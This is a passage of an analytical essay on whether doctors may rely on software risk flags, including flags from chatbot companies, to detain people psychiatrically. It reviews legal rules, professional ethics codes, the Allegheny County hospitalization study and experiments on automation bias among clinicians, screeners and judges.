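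*Varbanov v. Bulgaria* (2000) is closer to the problem of flags. A prosecutor sent Varbanov to a psychiatric hospital to be examined, without first asking any doctor whether he seemed ill. The Court found a violation, even though Bulgaria could fairly say that it detained him to get a medical opinion. It reasoned that nothing had prevented a psychiatrist from at least reading the file beforehand.

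Under the judgment, authorities should normally consult a medical expert before detaining someone. In an urgent case, or after an arrest for violent behavior, they may get the expert's opinion immediately afterwards. If the person refuses to be examined, an expert must at least assess the file. In every case, the opinion must address the person's mental health at the time and cannot be based solely on past events.

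This last requirement is hard to reconcile with detaining someone on a risk score from medical records, because the score mostly reflects past events even if it was computed that day. A recent message is better evidence of a person's present state, but a medical expert still has to interpret it.

The exception for people who refuse an examination allows an assessment on paper, but not one made by software. OpenAI's process includes mental health experts for difficult cases, but they help decide whether to notify the police, not whether someone has a disorder that warrants confinement.

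### What the profession requires

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) ethics code contains the most direct rule on signing without an examination. An annotation to the code says a psychiatrist may let a certification be used for involuntary treatment "only following his or her personal examination of that person" (American Psychiatric Association, 2013). The psychiatrist must also find that mental illness prevents the person from judging their own best interests, and that substantial impairment to the person or others is likely without treatment. The annotation makes no exception for reliable reports from others. The APA's ethics committee was still applying the annotated code in its *Opinions of the Ethics Committee* (2025).

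The annotation refers to involuntary treatment, so a psychiatrist in Robbins's position might argue that it does not apply because he had authorized only an evaluation. The APA can investigate only its own members, and many doctors who decide on holds are emergency physicians who do not belong to it. The code also describes its principles as standards of conduct, not laws. A court might still consider the code as evidence of what the profession generally accepts, which matters under *Rodriguez*.

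Two nearby rules in the code make it harder to get around the annotation. Psychiatrists who supervise other mental health workers must not let anyone use them as a "figurehead", and they must not delegate to a nonmedical person any matter that requires professional medical judgment. Software is not a person, but a psychiatrist who routinely signs whatever a flag recommends would be a figurehead in the ordinary sense of the word.

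The code also bars psychiatrists from giving professional opinions about public figures they have not examined and who have not authorized the opinion. In its *Ethics Information*, the Maryland Psychiatric Society explains that such opinions depart from established methods, which require psychiatrists to study a person's medical history carefully and examine the person first-hand. A flagged person is in a worse position than a public figure because a mistaken opinion can lead directly to detention.

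Statements about AI lead to the same result. In April 2024, delegates of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. According to Law360, the policy treats "failure to apply human judgment to any output of AI" as a violation of a doctor's professional duties. The federation only advises, but individual boards can discipline doctors, and some have issued their own policies. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) holds doctors and physician assistants responsible for using every tool ethically and safely, however complex it is and wherever it comes from. Under that wording, a doctor could not excuse herself by saying that a school or a chatbot company supplied the flag.

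The APA's *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2024) says that AI should not replace clinicians, and that clinicians should tell patients if AI is driving decisions about their care. It lists several applications that may carry "high or unacceptable risk", including automated diagnosis from medical records and the use of patients' data, such as social media activity, to generate risk scores. Those two applications are among the main sources of the flags that reach hospitals.

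The more recent *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, covers AI in mental health care for children and adolescents generally. In it, the academy called for state and federal rules to ensure that automated systems do not "override clinical judgment". It also wants doctors to tell families when they use AI. The call for rules suggests that the academy did not consider the existing ones sufficient.

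All these statements assume that a doctor makes the final decision, which may not remain true. In May 2026, the FSMB formed a group to draft recommendations on AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor (FSMB, 2026). Several US jurisdictions have proposed or set up programs to test such tools. Any proposal to let an AI tool authorize a hold would still have to address the statutes that require a clinician to examine the person.

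### Rules for the software

Under the United States' 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained this test in guidance in 2022 and revised the guidance in January 2026. The test itself comes from the statute, so the agency cannot drop it. In the 2022 version, the FDA advised developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used to build it and how they tested it. Doctors in emergency departments often have to act urgently, and the FDA warned that automation bias gets worse in such situations because people have less time to consider other information.

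A bare score would have trouble passing the test. If a screen shows only "high risk: top 0.1%", a doctor can't tell whether the number reflects last week's overdose or a prescription from four years ago. If it lists the entries that contributed most, she can look them up and ask about them. The test does not govern when a doctor may detain someone, and passing it does not make a program accurate. The exemption also covers only recommendations to health professionals. A company that sends a flag to the police cannot use it, although its software may not count as a medical device even without the exemption.

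In European data protection law, the issue is instead who really made the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. Such decisions are lawful only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent or a law that provides safeguards. The Court was concerned that if only the lender had made a decision, the agency would not have to explain anything, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

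A patient who asks why she is in hospital could fall into the same gap if the doctor tells her that the software rated her as high-risk and the company says that the doctor decided. By analogy with *SCHUFA*, the doctor's signature would not by itself stop the score from counting as an automated decision if the doctor had relied heavily on it. The analogy is untested. The case concerned a contract, not a detention, and separate EU rules cover data that police use for law enforcement. A flag that a human reviewer has properly assessed may not be an automated decision. English courts do not have to follow the ruling, because it came after the United Kingdom left the EU.

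The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Hospitals that use them must assign the oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The high-risk category includes systems for triaging emergency patients and many programs that count as medical devices. It may not include a chatbot company's safety filter, even if an alert from the filter ends up in a patient's chart.

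The Act as adopted in 2024 set the oversight duty to start on August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as triage, and on August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for medical devices. A hospital should therefore check the amended text before assuming that the duty already applies to its software. The hospital's duties under national detention law apply in the meantime.

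### Where ordinary reliance ends

Emergency doctors could fairly object that they routinely rely on other people's reports. *Civil Commitment*, Colucciello's guide for emergency physicians, describes desperate families, police officers and paramedics turning to the emergency department for help with people in crisis. Some of these patients are too drunk, frightened or confused to give any history. A doctor who believed only what she had seen herself would send home some suicidal patients, including people who had said goodbye to their children an hour earlier.

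The law accepts this kind of reliance. Florida's statute requires it, and nobody in *Rodriguez* criticized Sweeney for phoning the roommate. *Civil Commitment*, a case note in the journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, describes a ruling about social workers who started commitment proceedings against a Mr. Vallen based on the well-documented views of people involved in his treatment. The appeals court held that such information had only to be reasonably trustworthy and enough to persuade a reasonably cautious person that commitment was necessary. It also accepted that new information about his dangerousness could override a social worker's earlier evaluations.

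A flag can meet that standard in part. The original messages, with their dates and the surrounding conversation, may be as trustworthy as a relative's account, and sometimes more so, because nobody has to remember what the person wrote. But a report that software rated someone "high risk" contains only a conclusion, and a doctor working overnight is unlikely to reach anyone who can explain it. Vallen's treatment providers, by contrast, knew him and had recorded their reasons, and a paramedic who reports an empty pill bottle on the floor has described something the doctor can ask about.

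A suicide risk score differs from a blood test, which doctors act on without repeating. A potassium test measures something in the patient's blood today, while a risk score estimates how often people with similar records come to harm. Most people with high scores do not come to harm in the period the score covers. Also, no statute requires a doctor to check a potassium result personally, but legislatures require a personal examination for detention because the decision depends so much on the person's condition at the time.

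The hospital's expert in *Rodriguez*, Dr. Michael Allen, made a better argument for acting on incomplete information. Allen, who ran Bellevue's psychiatric emergency program, testified that an emergency admission is itself one way to learn more about a patient. On this view, a doctor worried by a flag could admit the person first and investigate afterwards. This is partly right, since an emergency hold exists to allow an evaluation. But a doctor can nearly always learn more by keeping a patient longer, so if wanting more information were enough, the detention criteria would hardly limit detention. The doctor needs some evidence that the person already meets the criteria, and the hold then gives her time to test that evidence.

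The hardest case is a patient who won't talk. Suppose the man who wrote about Sunday sits in the emergency department and refuses to answer. The doctor can still watch how he behaves, read the whole conversation and phone his sister. If the sister says that he gave away his dog yesterday and left a note, the doctor may well have grounds for a hold, and she can examine him again when he is calmer. If the sister says that he is flying to Lisbon on Sunday, the message may only refer to the trip. But if nobody answers, he seems composed and the conversation is ambiguous, the doctor has only his silence and the company's rating. A man whom police have just taken from his home may have good reasons to keep quiet, so his silence is not evidence of a mental disorder, and the doctor would have no observation of her own to support a certificate.

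## If a model predicts better than a doctor, why should the doctor decide?

A better prediction would improve one part of the decision to detain someone, but the decision also depends on matters that a risk score does not cover. Current models are too inaccurate for hospitals to detain people on a score alone, but that inaccuracy is a weak defense of the doctor's role because models may improve and doctors are not very good at predicting harm either.

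### The case for deferring to the model

Psychologists have compared clinicians with statistical formulas since at least 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistics should play a larger part in clinical decisions. According to Holm (2024), in *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, a 1970 review of predictions about psychiatric patients found the statistical ones at least as accurate as the clinicians', and Meehl and two colleagues reached the same conclusion in 1989.

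*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 comparisons of predictions by clinicians and by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians did substantially better in only a few studies. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which complicates the case for the personal examination. However, the studies covered many kinds of prediction, so the average may not apply to emergency holds.

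A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and it can draw on data from far more patients than any doctor will ever meet. Meehl distinguished collecting information from combining it, and his argument for formulas mostly concerned combining. On this view, a doctor should still interview the patient and record what she finds, but a formula should then calculate the risk.

Doctors also disagree with one another. Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026), in *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, gave 246 US psychiatrists and trainees short descriptions of emergency patients and asked whether they would admit each one. Everyone admitted the patient written as a clear case for hospitalization, and all but one discharged the patient written as a clear case for discharge. Of the five harder cases,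 the average respondent admitted about half, but some admitted none and others all five.

Respondents in the Northeast and Southeast admitted more of these patients, as did those with more paternalistic views. Years of experience made no detectable difference. A decision about someone's freedom is hard to defend if it depends on where the psychiatrist works, though these were written cases and only 31% of the people invited gave usable answers.

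### How the Allegheny County study worked

Doctors in Allegheny County also disagree about which real patients to hospitalize, and Emanuel and colleagues used that disagreement to estimate the effects of hospitalization. Hospitalizing people at random would be unethical, and comparing patients whom doctors hospitalized with those they sent home is unreliable because the two groups differ from the start. That comparison shows no significant difference in deaths or violent crime charges, but the groups' initial differences could mask either a benefit or a harm.

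In Allegheny County, the way emergency patients are matched with doctors partly resembles random assignment in a trial. When an emergency physician finishes a case, she takes the most urgent patient on the list, so which doctor evaluates a person depends largely on who is free. A physician at the 5th percentile of strictness hospitalized 64% of the people she evaluated, and one at the 95th percentile hospitalized 93%.

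The study covers 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 by 424 physicians at 14 hospitals, between June 2014 and the end of 2023. For each patient, the researchers calculated how often that patient's physician hospitalized people, compared with colleagues who worked at the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day. They left out the patient's own case so it could not influence the measure.

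Suppose 1,000 patients see doctors whose hospitalization rate is 10 percentage points higher than their colleagues'. By the study's estimates, about 83 more of these patients would be hospitalized than if they had seen the colleagues. Within three months, about 2.1 more would be charged with a violent crime, and about 0.8 more would die by suicide or overdose. If hospitalization is the only reason for the extra harm, it raises the risk for the additional patients hospitalized, on average, by about 2.5 percentage points for a violent crime charge (2.1 divided by 83) and 1.0 for death by suicide or overdose (0.8 divided by 83). Economists call this method instrumental variables.

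Without rounding, the estimate for violent charges is 2.6 points, so the study implies that hospitalization nearly doubled both risks. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 4.8 points for charges and 0.2 to 1.8 points for deaths. They may also have changed since the July 2025 report. A later abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Is involuntary hospitalization working?* (2025), describes the risk of death as more than doubling rather than nearly doubling.

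#### Which patients it describes

The estimates apply only to judgment calls, patients whom some of these physicians would hospitalize and others would not. These patients made up about 43% of the people evaluated. Researchers cannot tell whether a particular patient was a judgment call, but they can estimate the group's characteristics. Its members were more likely than the whole sample to be men and to have an earlier criminal charge or emergency visit. Relatives had referred 63% of them, compared with 49% of the whole sample. Among patients with publicly funded medical records, those in this group were less likely to have a diagnosis of serious mental illness.

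The study excludes children, so it provides no direct evidence about the students in Polk County, and it does not identify cases that began with software. It also found no effect on violent charges among people police had referred, which limits what it can show about flags, because many people flagged by software would reach the hospital through the police.

Lost work and housing may explain some of the harm. Hospitalization reduced earnings by about $1,100 in the following quarter, mainly among patients whose stays a court had extended beyond five days. It also raised homeless shelter use by 1.5 percentage points in the following month among people who had not stayed in a shelter during the previous year. The researchers found no sign that it led patients to get more outpatient care or fill more antipsychotic prescriptions.

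### Criticisms of the study

The essayist deBoer makes the most detailed criticism in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He points out that serious mental illness was much more common among hospitalized patients than among those whom doctors released, so illness could explain why the hospitalized patients had worse outcomes. This would invalidate a direct comparison of the two groups, but the study compares people who happened to see stricter doctors with people who happened to see more lenient ones. deBoer also describes the judgment calls as patients about whom two doctors gave conflicting opinions, but the study infers disagreement from how different doctors treated similar patients.

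His doubts about random assignment are more serious. For example, a nurse might steer difficult patients toward a particular doctor. The researchers found no significant relationship between patients' recorded characteristics, including the reason for referral, and how strict their doctor was. But strict doctors could still have seen patients who were worse off in ways that weren't recorded.

The method also assumes that a doctor affects the outcome only by deciding whether to hospitalize. deBoer objects that doctors also give advice, make referrals and write notes that influence later care. No test can rule this out. In the study's favor, other doctors treat patients on the ward, and a court decides whether to extend a stay. But if lenient doctors also give better advice to the people they send home, the study overstates the harm of hospitalization, because some of the difference in outcomes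 comes from that advice.

Another assumption is that stricter doctors are, on average, stricter about all kinds of patients. This might not hold if one doctor worries most about suicidal talk and another about aggression. Pim Welle, one of the researchers, told the psychiatrist Awais Aftab that doctors' tendencies were fairly constant across groups of patients (Aftab, in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*). The published relationships between doctors' strictness with different groups are all positive but modest, perhaps because the average doctor had only about 39 first-time evaluations. More reassuringly, the results were similar when the researchers measured strictness separately for patients who had and had not attempted suicide, and again for patients who did and did not seem dangerous to others.

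deBoer also worries that deaths and violent charges are rare enough for chance to mislead. Welle replied that the results would not be statistically significant if the sample were too small. That is only a partial answer, because a significant estimate of a rare outcome can still be much too large.

It is also unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. Allegheny County's doctors hospitalized 78% of the people they evaluated, and a shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012 probably made them more cautious. Where doctors hospitalize fewer people, patients in doubtful cases may be sicker and more likely to benefit. These criticisms justify waiting for a replication before relying on the exact numbers, but they are not evidence that hospitalization helps in doubtful cases.

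### What the study means for doctors and models

The study is a reason not to trust doctors blindly. In judgment-call cases, whether a patient goes home depends on which doctor is on duty, and detention seems to do more harm than release on average. Alex Jutca, who directs the county's analytics office, told the Pittsburgh news outlet Public Source, in a story MindSite News republished, that the research "should not have been possible", because doctors' decisions should not vary enough to permit it. In *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, published in Psychiatry at the Margins, Aftab concludes that when reasonable clinicians would disagree about a hold, the doctor should send the person home.

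The study's finding is also a reason not to detain more people because of predictions. If a flag persuades a doctor to hold someone she would otherwise have released, that person's case was probably a close call, like those of the patients in the study. A hospital that detained people in doubtful cases because of a flag would increase the kind of hospitalization that appears to do harm.

However, the researchers did not test a model against the doctors. A model might reduce harm by sending more people home, or at least by treating similar patients alike. The study also does not show that doctors should stop using holds. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”* warns against concluding that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good. Patients whom every doctor would hospitalize may well benefit.

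### The law requires more than a prediction

A risk score covers weeks or months, while the detention criteria usually require a mental disorder and a present danger. The doctor must often also consider whether a less restrictive option would keep people safe.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that a man has a 30% chance of harming himself within a year. He might have a long history of self-harm but no wish to hurt himself tonight. He might be suicidal tonight but have a sister who can stay with him and lock away his pills. Or he might be desperate because he is about to lose his home, but have no mental disorder. The 30% could be accurate in all three situations, and a hold might be unlawful in each.

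Developers could instead train a model to predict whether someone meets the legal criteria. But hospital records mostly show what doctors decided, so label bias would return. The model might be more consistent than any one doctor, which would be an improvement, but it would also repeat any mistake that most doctors made.

Someone also has to choose how much risk justifies detention, and that choice is partly ethical. In Holm's example of a model for diagnosing depression, designers who want equal error rates for men and women will usually need a different cut-off for each sex, so a man and a woman with the same estimated risk may get different results. With a single cut-off, the error rates may differ. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but someone would still have to decide who should bear them.

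If a model could reliably identify who would attempt suicide within 72 hours, a doctor would have little reason to dispute the danger. But she would still have to establish that the patient had a mental disorder and look for an alternative to detention.

### A high risk does not show that detention would help

Suppose Anna has a 10% chance of attempting suicide whether or not a hospital detains her. Ben's chance is 3% at home and 1% if the hospital detains him. A model that ranks people by risk would put Anna first, but detention would lower only Ben's risk.

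The Allegheny County estimates show the same problem with real patients. Among patients whose cases were judgment calls, 1.1% would have died by suicide or overdose within three months if doctors had sent them home, and 2.1% if doctors had hospitalized them. Even a model that perfectly predicted which patients would die if sent home would not predict their risk if hospitalized, which a doctor needs to know before she can say that detention would help.

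Emanuel and colleagues tested whether hospitalization helped people at higher risk more. They predicted each person's risk from county records, including information that the evaluating doctors did not have. The results were too noisy to interpret, partly because the records predicted the outcomes poorly. People with the highest predicted risk may still benefit most, but nobody has shown that they do.

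Doctors also have trouble judging whether a hospital stay would help a patient. A doctor may see a specific way it could, such as restarting a medication that worked last year, but she seldom learns what would have happened if she had decided differently. Lavie and colleagues found that psychiatrists were more likely to admit patients if they believed more strongly in the benefits of involuntary admission, a belief that may be wrong.

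This objection would hold even if a model predicted harm perfectly. To overcome it, researchers would need a model that estimates the difference between a person's risk in the hospital and at home. They might build one by studying places where patients are assigned to doctors at random, but they would need many more patients than Allegheny County has provided. If such a model estimated the difference better than doctors can, this part of the argument would favor the model.

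### The person can answer an examiner

A woman flagged for a message can tell an examiner that her brother typed it or that she was quoting a song, but the score will not change unless someone enters the new information and reruns the model.

This matters for accuracy as well as fairness. A score reflects what happens to people with similar records, but Holm points out that a person may have some other feature that makes the outcome far more or less likely. Meehl's own example was a man who goes to the movies every week. A formula would predict that he will go this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction.

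Meehl and his colleagues warned that clinicians who may override a formula whenever they see an exception tend to do so too often. A patient who still intends to kill himself may also say that he was joking to avoid detention, and a sympathetic doctor may believe him. Interviewing the patient doesn't require a doctor either, since a chatbot could ask the same questions and a model could use the replies.

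If models became much more accurate, the person's answers would matter less as evidence, but the fairness argument would remain. Even if 99 of every 100 people a model selected for detention were dangerous, the other one would need a way to show that the model was wrong about her. Someone would have to listen to her and have the power to release her. That could be a judge or a doctor, so the fairness argument supports a real hearing more strongly than it supports medical authority.

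### An examination helps only if it adds evidence

Suppose a flag puts someone's risk of harm at 1%. How much an examination changes that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio of what the doctor finds, which is how many times more common the finding is among people who will come to harm than among those who will not. A ratio below 1 lowers the estimate, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

A risk of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. A worrying examination with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 99, a risk of about 9%. A reassuring examination with a ratio of 0.2 lowers them to 0.2 to 99, a risk of about 0.2%. The person's risk is about 45 times higher after the worrying examination than after the reassuring one, so the examination is very informative.

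Now suppose the examiner simply repeats the flag. She would write "high risk" about every flagged person, whether or not they were going to come to harm, so her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the risk is still 1%. But someone who reads her note as a separate worrying finding, and multiplies the odds by 10 again, will put the risk at 9%. Her note looks the same as it would if she had examined the person properly.

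Even occasional copying makes an examiner's worry a much less accurate sign of harm. If 100 of 10,000 flagged people will come to harm, an examiner with the ratios above would be worried about 82 of those 100 and about 808 of the other 9,900, so about 9% of the people she worried about would come to harm. If she copied the flag in a random tenth of cases and examined everyone else properly, she would be worried about roughly 83 of the 100 and 1,717 of the others, and that share would fall below 5%. If she copied it in half of cases, the share would be less than 2%.

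A doctor can also double-count evidence without reading the flag. If a patient's score is high because of an overdose two years ago, and the patient tells the doctor about that overdose, the account adds little to the score. The patient's plans for tonight would probably add new information.

These ratios are illustrative, and a real emergency examination may be less informative. Psychiatry at the Margins goes further, saying that no method of assessing risk is reasonably accurate. If the initial risk is 1%, even a ratio of 10 would mean that about 91% of the people who worried the examiner would not come to harm. Raising that risk to 50% would take a finding with a ratio of 99. A vague impression that someone seems low could hardly be that informative, but an examiner might reasonably treat a loaded gun and a stated plan for tonight as strong enough.

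If models became much more accurate, the same examination would change fewer decisions.

| Risk after the flag | After a worrying examination (ratio 10) | After a reassuring examination (ratio 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 91% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 64% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 95% |

If the risk were 50% before the examination, the findings could still determine whether a hold is justified. If it were 99%, a reassuring examination would lower it only to 95%, and a doctor who released the person because they seemed fine would usually be making a mistake.

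The arithmetic supports an independent examination, but it does not show that the doctor should make the final calculation. Someone who agrees with Meehl could ask her to record her findings and let a formula combine them with the flag. The formula might well do this better than she would, as long as its designers knew how much the flag had influenced her findings.

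## Does a doctor who has seen a flag still judge independently?

A published teaching case, a composite of several real patients, begins with a confused 45-year-old man wandering in a street. An ambulance crew takes him to an emergency department, where the physician has to close two alerts, one for high suicide risk and one for high violence risk, before reading the man's electronic record. The record lists psychosis and stimulant use. Other patients are waiting, and a trauma case is minutes away. The physician evaluates the man briefly, places him on a hold for grave disability and asks the psychiatry department for help.

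The man goes to a locked psychiatric unit. The next day he develops a fever, and a nurse finds an infected wound on his inner thigh. A medical team concludes that his confusion probably comes from sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and delirium (sudden confusion that physical illness can cause). He moves to a medical unit a day late.

Both alerts may have been accurate, since a man with that history could well be at unusual risk of suicide, but that risk did not explain his confusion. The alerts led the physician to think first of a psychiatric explanation, and neither he nor the psychiatric consultant took an adequate history or did a complete physical examination. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first information one receives.

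Doctors misdiagnosed delirium long before software raised flags. Studies have estimated that 46% to 64% of delirium patients referred to psychiatry arrive with the wrong diagnosis, often when they have a psychiatric history. The man's history and the crowded department might have been enough to mislead the physician without any alert. Experiments can isolate the effect of an alert because researchers can change the machine's advice while keeping the patient the same. These experiments suggest that doctors often abandon a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice, but that people in some jobs resist it fairly well.

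### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of training on using such systems and evaluating their output. The researchers planted errors in the suggestions given to half of the physicians, in three of the six cases.

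*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received chatbot suggestions with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

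*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of a remedy. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the suggestions.

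A hospital could adopt part of this remedy by showing the positive predictive value next to each flag. The traffic light would be harder to copy because it is useful only if the other models make different mistakes, and risk models that use the same medical record may well make the same ones.

Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%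 and 45.5%.

Doctors who decide before they see advice can still be swayed by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

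The physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which they thought a cited source supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 in which they thought none did. A flag that quotes a patient's message may be persuasive in the same way, because a real quotation can make the rating beside it seem better supported than it is.

Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. When a screen lists the reasons for a score, the doctor still has to check them.

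### Advice to act and alerts to look

The wording of an alert can also matter. In an experiment closely related to psychiatric holds, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between medical help and the police. MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* gives the example of a man found delirious at home who "has not consumed any drugs or alcohol, as he is a practicing Muslim".

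*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports that clinicians and lay people showed no bias in their decisions without AI advice. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose to call the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the algorithm gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation.

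This is a reason for a school or chatbot company to report that "the message mentions an overdose" and leave out "emergency detention recommended". But descriptive wording may not be enough, since the alerts in the teaching case contained no recommendations and still led the physician toward the wrong diagnosis.

The best trial of suicide-risk alerts in real clinics used them only to prompt a conversation. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) ran a model at check-in for three groups of neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days, and the estimate was at least 2% in 596 of 7,732 visits. In a random half of those 596 visits, the clinician got a pop-up, while in the rest the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared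 in a side panel that didn't interrupt the clinician.

Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and in 4% of those with the side panel. The pop-up got their attention, but they did not simply obey it, since they decided against an assessment in more than half of the visits where it appeared. They documented only 63 of the 121 assessments they said they would do, which should worry a hospital that relies on a doctor's click as proof of human judgment.

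The scores may have been too high for these clinics. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. The medical center's records showed no attempts and no psychiatric hospitalizations. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, and the trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented any. But a doctor who took the percentage literally would probably have overestimated the danger.

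### Screeners and judges who overrode the machine

The strongest evidence that people don't simply follow a score comes from child welfare, again from Allegheny County. Since August 2016, workers who answer the county's child-abuse hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the software marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

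For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct ones. Workers had investigated 66% of all the cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory only because of the fault. They could not have known about the fault, so they must have been responding to something in the case other than the score.

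They were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. When a score was too high, they showed little sign of noticing except in the top range, and even there they investigated most of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory. For psychiatric holds, a score that is too high is the more worrying mistake because it can lead to someone being detained.

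De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did as well as they did. The workers heard the details of the call and could open the county records behind the score, where the correct information still appeared. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The study was retrospective, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered, or whether someone who had always worked with a score would do as well.

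Judges who receive risk scores also often ignore them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on bail and sentencing and finds no sign of general over-reliance. In the first randomized field trial, judges followed the software's recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no recommendation. Another study found that the influence of such recommendations shrank over time.

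Overriding a score does not always improve the decision. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges did better than the algorithm because they responded to relevant facts, such as a violent charge. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which are weak evidence of whether someone will break the terms of release. A psychiatrist who overrides a flag because a patient is well dressed and polite would be judging independently, but also on weak evidence.

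### What carries over to a psychiatric emergency

These studies disagree partly because they concern different tasks. Automation bias has mostly appeared in diagnosis, where the correct answer already exists. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on predicting what people will do has more often found the opposite, that users reject even good advice. A doctor deciding on a hold must both diagnose a present disorder and judge a future danger, so evidence from radiology and from bail hearings is relevant, though neither fits exactly.

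Conditions in an emergency department make deference more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong output. The doctor who first sees a flagged patient may be a trainee or an emergency physician, and she can rarely check how a company reached its rating.

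In surveys of 68 mental health clinicians in 2018 and 2019, 87% considered it worse to miss someone at risk than to flag someone who was not. Nearly half said that if they received a suicide-risk flag with an explanation, they would require the patient to go to an emergency department or an inpatient unit. The patient was hypothetical, but these answers suggest that many clinicians would treat a flag as a reason to act before seeing the patient.

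The harm from deference also depends on how often the software is wrong. In a randomized trial of software for reading lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports wrong predictions in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted the error and lost accuracy. If emergency department doctors also adopted only a tenth of wrong flags, but 95 of every 100 flags were wrong, nine or ten of every 100 flagged patients would still be held because of a mistaken flag.

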